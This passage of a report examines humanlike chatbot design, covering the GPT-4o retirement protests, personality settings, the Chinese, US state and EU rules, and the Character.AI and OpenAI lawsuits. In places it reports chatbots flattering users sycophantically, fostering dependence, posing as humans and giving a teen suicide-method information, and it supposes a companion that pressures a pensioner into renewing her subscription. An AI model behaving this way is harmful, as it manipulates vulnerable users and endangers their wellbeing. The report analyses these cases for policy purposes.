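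The protests also don't isolate the effect of manner, because OpenAI replaced the whole model. People lost a system whose quirks they had learned and built their work around. Some may also have missed its agreement more than its warmth, since GPT-4o could be so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update for flattering users. Users called the later models "cold" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, disputes, as its title indicates, that the models became less empathetic.

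Taking away a humanlike manner also hurts people more than never offering it, because someone who starts with a plain chatbot hasn't lost a friend. The protests are therefore a better argument for long notice and gradual change than for making the next chatbot humanlike. They also give companies a reason not to encourage attachment to a model they will eventually retire.

The attachment can last for months after a model is withdrawn. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaign in October 2026 for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that it could survive without the company. In November, after OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December, the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked the company to keep them available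 alongside the new one. It mentions work, education and accessibility, so the losses it describes are practical as well as emotional.

### Letting users choose

OpenAI responded mainly by offering settings. By January 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. These settings could satisfy both people who want a companion and people who find one irritating.

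Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues tested a more elaborate version with 60 people in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026). Eight sliders controlled traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants set all eight, then could move one after each exchange as they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich and a difficult team. For the deadline, 47% ended with a lively, sociable partner and 38% preferred a calm assistant that scored low on most traits except helpfulness, so no single default would have suited both groups.

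A quarter of participants noticed little effect from moving the sliders, and seven asked for ready-made personalities to start from. Participants trusted this chatbot more after using it than they had trusted AI in general beforehand, but nobody used a version with a fixed personality, so the sliders may not have been the reason.

Each conversation lasted only six exchanges, a serious limitation because people's first choice can be a poor guide to what will be good for them. The appeal of warmth faded in the British trial, and the affirming style that people preferred in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues left users slightly less satisfied with their real social lives. People may also choose a chatbot that resembles them. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues had language models imitate traits such as anxiety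 and extroversion, and found that people felt an affinity with an AI that shared their own. An anxious person might therefore feel closest to a chatbot that sounds anxious, which may not help them most.

A single setting also works against matching the manner to the purpose. Techzine reports that changes to ChatGPT's traits apply across all conversations, so a user who turns up the warmth after a bad day will still have it turned up when asking about a drug dose. Shi and colleagues found that models were more honest when their tone varied with the subject than when they were always warm.

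This evidence doesn't justify refusing adults a warm chatbot, since the trials found no average harm to health from warmth over four weeks, but it does affect how companies should offer one. They could use a plain style for factual questions unless the user asks otherwise, make the chatbot warm without making it more agreeable, and ask users to reconsider their settings after a month. A trial could test the last idea by prompting only some users to reconsider, then comparing the two groups' wellbeing and attachment to the chatbot later.

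### What companies gain

Companies have commercial reasons to prefer a humanlike manner. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people sent more messages to the more humanlike chatbot, even though they did not trust it more. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* cites meta-analyses in which humanlike design generally improved customers' responses, but warns that too much can make customers uneasy. The University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) says a chatbot with a personality can be "sticky", so people spend more time with it and reveal more about themselves. Peter and colleagues warn of large-scale manipulation, such as a trusted AI companion recommending a product in passing.

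Evidence from actual sales is weaker. Wu reports that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. But the launch also brought new abilities and a lot of publicity, so we can't tell how much the model's manner contributed.

Longer conversations are not always profitable either. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it gains only if the conversations help it keep subscribers, sell advertising or collect useful data. Companies also face pressure to reduce emotional reliance. OpenAI presented less of it as an improvement in GPT-5, and retired GPT-4o despite the protests. But it has kept adjusting its models' tone in response to feedback, most clearly in GPT-5.3 Instant, an update that OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe as focused on "tone, relevance, and conversational flow".

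## How do laws and courts treat humanlike design?

Several governments now regulate how a chatbot presents itself separately from what it can do. China and a growing number of US states restrict some humanlike behaviours, mostly to protect children, while the European Union (EU) mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. These rules barely restrict everyday cues such as "I", a name or an apology. US courts have also begun to hear claims that humanlike design makes a chatbot a defective product. In some states, such a claim depends on a question much like whether the harms of humanlike design can be separated from it.

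The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | In force? | Humanlike cues it restricts | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Since 15 July 2026 | Flattery that causes dependence; virtual partners and relatives for minors | Only if they offer continuing emotional interaction |
| New York's companion law | Since 5 November 2025 | None, but requires reminders | Only if they fit a fairly narrow definition |
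| California's SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | None, but requires some notices | Probably some |
| California's Adam's Law | Most duties start on 1 July 2027 | With children, claims of feeling, simulated romance and excessive praise | Probably some |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 | None, but requires a notice | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since 2 February 2025 | Any cue, but only as part of harmful manipulation | Yes |

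### China's rules on emotional companionship

In April 2026, five Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services". The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that these are the first Chinese rules to treat the influence of humanlike design as the main risk.

According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, the measures define such a service as one that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offers the public continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the measures if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Adding the word "continuing" narrowed the scope from the December 2025 draft, published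 in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), which covered emotional interaction of any kind.

An assistant that sympathises once with a tenant over a lost deposit therefore probably falls outside the rules. It is less clear whether the rules apply if a lonely user confides in the same assistant every night. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures' definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and want a general description with a list of examples.

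The measures bar companies from flattering users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Companies also may not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact or creating addiction. These rules target agreeableness and commercial purpose more than humanlike manner, and a service can keep its name, voice and warmth. The measures also encourage companies to develop companions for older people. The rule on flattery may be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that a user's dependence came from the flattery rather than from loneliness or the subject of conversation.

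Minors get stricter protection. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. The ban covers the role rather than a list of cues, so a company can't comply by making a virtual partner less affectionate.

The service must tell every user that they are dealing with an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind them to watch the time, and if it detects signs of excessive dependence, it must show a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI. These notices would go to the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear such reminders could hurt. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold them there. Companies must also announce in advance when they plan to close a service, which matters to anyone who has grown attached to a character.

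Fines under the measures are small, at up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations and 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. Companies can also face penalties under other laws, and regulators can order them to stop providing the service, which probably matters more to a large company than the fines. 董 and 汪 also object that the measures use a single criterion to identify vulnerable people, and they propose considering mental state as well. The measures require companies to intervene when any user is in extreme distress, but they give little special protection to an isolated adult who is not in crisis.

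### Reminders and notices in US states

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and it also excludes some video-game characters and voice assistants. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong think it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because a product can qualify without being designed for companionship.

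This definition combines manner with ability, as Suleyman's list of ingredients for seemingly conscious AI does.

For adult users, SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Nearly everyone can already tell that a typical assistant is an AI, so the company may not have to notify most adults. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps against sexual content. Every companion chatbot must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, whatever the user's age. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

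New York requires reminders for adults too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's definition of a companion mentions retaining a user's history and starting unprompted exchanges, while California's does not. An assistant that only answers questions is therefore less likely to fall under New York's law.

About a dozen states had passed companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The laws differ mainly in which users companies must remind and how often.

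| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |

Not all of these laws have taken effect. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists start dates of 1 January 2027 for Oregon and Washington, and 1 July 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska. The laws also differ in whether they cover ordinary assistants. Many exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, but Eichen and Leong describe Colorado's requirement to estimate users' ages as applying to any conversational AI service open to the public.

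Some states go beyond reminders and restrict what a chatbot may pretend to be. Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Oregon will require companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, as MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Washington's restrictions for minors cover imitating a romantic partner and asking for purchases to keep a relationship going.

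### The cues that Adam's Law restricts

California's second chatbot law lists humanlike behaviours in more detail than any of the other rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI, whose chatbot he had been using, supports it.

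The text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
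- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for gifts or purchases as the price of continuing the relationship

Much of this is what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking behaviour, which increased attachment in their trial of adults. The list does not include the word "I", names, voices, typing animations or jokes. It therefore relies on a limited version of separability, in which a company can remove the attempts to build a bond and leave the rest of the conversation intact.

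The scope of the ban on claiming emotion is unclear. A chatbot that says "I feel sad when you leave" plainly breaks it. "I'm sorry to hear this" also mentions a feeling, but most people would take it as politeness, and a company might reasonably argue that it doesn't claim an emotion. The law doesn't require a chatbot to deny having feelings. Claude's usual answer, that it doesn't know whether it has an inner life, would presumably be allowed, so companies could comply without training a model to deny feelings, which Anthropic fears might teach it to lie.

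Lawmakers narrowed the rule on sycophancy before they passed the bill. The June version banned validating users' preferences to increase engagement if this was likely to impair their judgment, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026). The final law refers only to excessive praise or flattery. A chatbot could probably still tell a teenager who had behaved badly that "the actions described were reasonable", because this isn't praise. Yet Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that agreement in that neutral tone swayed adults about as much as agreement from a friendly chatbot.

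The same analysis quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general list "anthropomorphization" among the "dark patterns" of AI companies. California law defines a dark pattern as a design that substantially impairs people's ability to choose for themselves. The letter shows that officials regard humanlike presentation as a hazard, but it is not evidence that the presentation impairs that ability.

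Other parts of Adam's Law would apply even if a chatbot did not sound human. The chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next by default, and a child may use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. The trials of adults give these limits little support, since they did not show that memory or heavy use does much harm.

A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. The second option would make the chatbot plainer for all Californians, but it would also impose the two-hour limit on every user not known to be an adult. Most companies will probably check ages instead.

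Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's special rules for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules start on 1 July, so the three-hour reminders appear to lapse for six months.

### Disclosure and manipulation in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. The requirement applies to general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. It does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, a test much like the one in SB 243. The rule may therefore change little for ChatGPT or Claude and matter more for phone calls and customer service chats.

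The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its best-known rules, but not this one. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027, while the substance of the transparency duties stayed the same. The amendments allowed extra time, until 2 December 2026, for marking AI-generated content, but AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes that this did not apply to the duties of companies whose systems talk to people.

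Article 50 does not limit how an AI talks to people once they know it is an AI. A companion app may tell these users that it loves and misses them. The rule addresses deception about identity, but the adults in the month-long British trial grew attached to a chatbot without being deceived about what it was.

Article 5 could apply to the humanlike manner itself. It bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Any humanlike cue could be part of such a technique, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm. Evidence of attachment alone, like that from the British trial, would not be enough. The case would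 be much stronger against an AI companion that told a lonely pensioner it would die unless she renewed her subscription.

### The Character.AI and OpenAI lawsuits

Plaintiffs in several US lawsuits have alleged that chatbots facilitated suicide or fostered dependence, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. In two of these cases, the plaintiffs rely heavily on the chatbots' humanlike features.

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her complaint alleged that the company had programmed its characters to pass as real people, including a psychotherapist and an adult lover. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She was also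 not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. The ruling therefore did not establish that humanlike design had contributed to the death. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegations never went to a jury.

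Conway's distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to a chatbot's humanlike cues. An avatar or a typing animation is clearly design. "I love you" is expression, but a company may have caused the chatbot to say it through design decisions, either in a system prompt or over months of training. Most of a chatbot's humanlike cues are wording, so how courts classify them depends largely on whether they examine the sentence itself or the process that produced it.

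Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through memory for personal details, "anthropomorphic mannerisms", sycophancy and constant availability. They also alleged that GPT-4o had given their son information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

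Of these alleged defects, only the mannerisms are clearly part of humanlike design. A jury could hold OpenAI liable for failing to end the conversations without deciding anything about the mannerisms, so a verdict for the family would not establish that humanlike design caused the harm unless the jury said so.

### Would a plainer chatbot have been safer?

In many US states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a better design was available. The usual wording comes from a 1998 summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. To use this test against humanlike design, a plaintiff would have to:

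1. describe a plainer chatbot that the company could have built
2. show that it would have reduced or prevented the harm
3. show that it would have remained useful enough, at a reasonable cost

The last two steps closely match the questions about harm and usefulness that arise when asking whether the harms of humanlike design can be separated from it. The plaintiff would not have to show that people stop treating a plainer chatbot as a person, unless the injury depended on their treating the chatbot as one.

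Plaintiffs have better evidence that a colder chatbot would still be useful than that a warm one causes harm. Cold models in earlier experiments largely kept their usefulness, but the trials have not shown that a warm manner causes serious injury. Even if it sometimes does, statistics about groups may not prove what happened to one person. If a feature doubles a risk, half of the people who are harmed while using it would not have been harmed without it. Some US courts therefore look for at least a doubling before they accept statistics alone as proof of what caused an individual's injury. In the British trial, the effect of warmth on possible signs of dependency was much smaller than a doubling. A plaintiff would need other evidence, such as chat logs in which the user acts on the belief that the chatbot cares.

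The two best-known cases began in states that don't require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015 and asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California accepts either that test or one that weighs risks against benefits. Under the second test, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would then need to explain what users gain from humanlike mannerisms that they couldn't get from a plainer chatbot, and uncertainty about what the mannerisms contribute would count against the company.

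European plaintiffs will soon be able to bring similar claims. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court could consider a plainer design as evidence of what people can expect, but the injured person wouldn't have to propose one.
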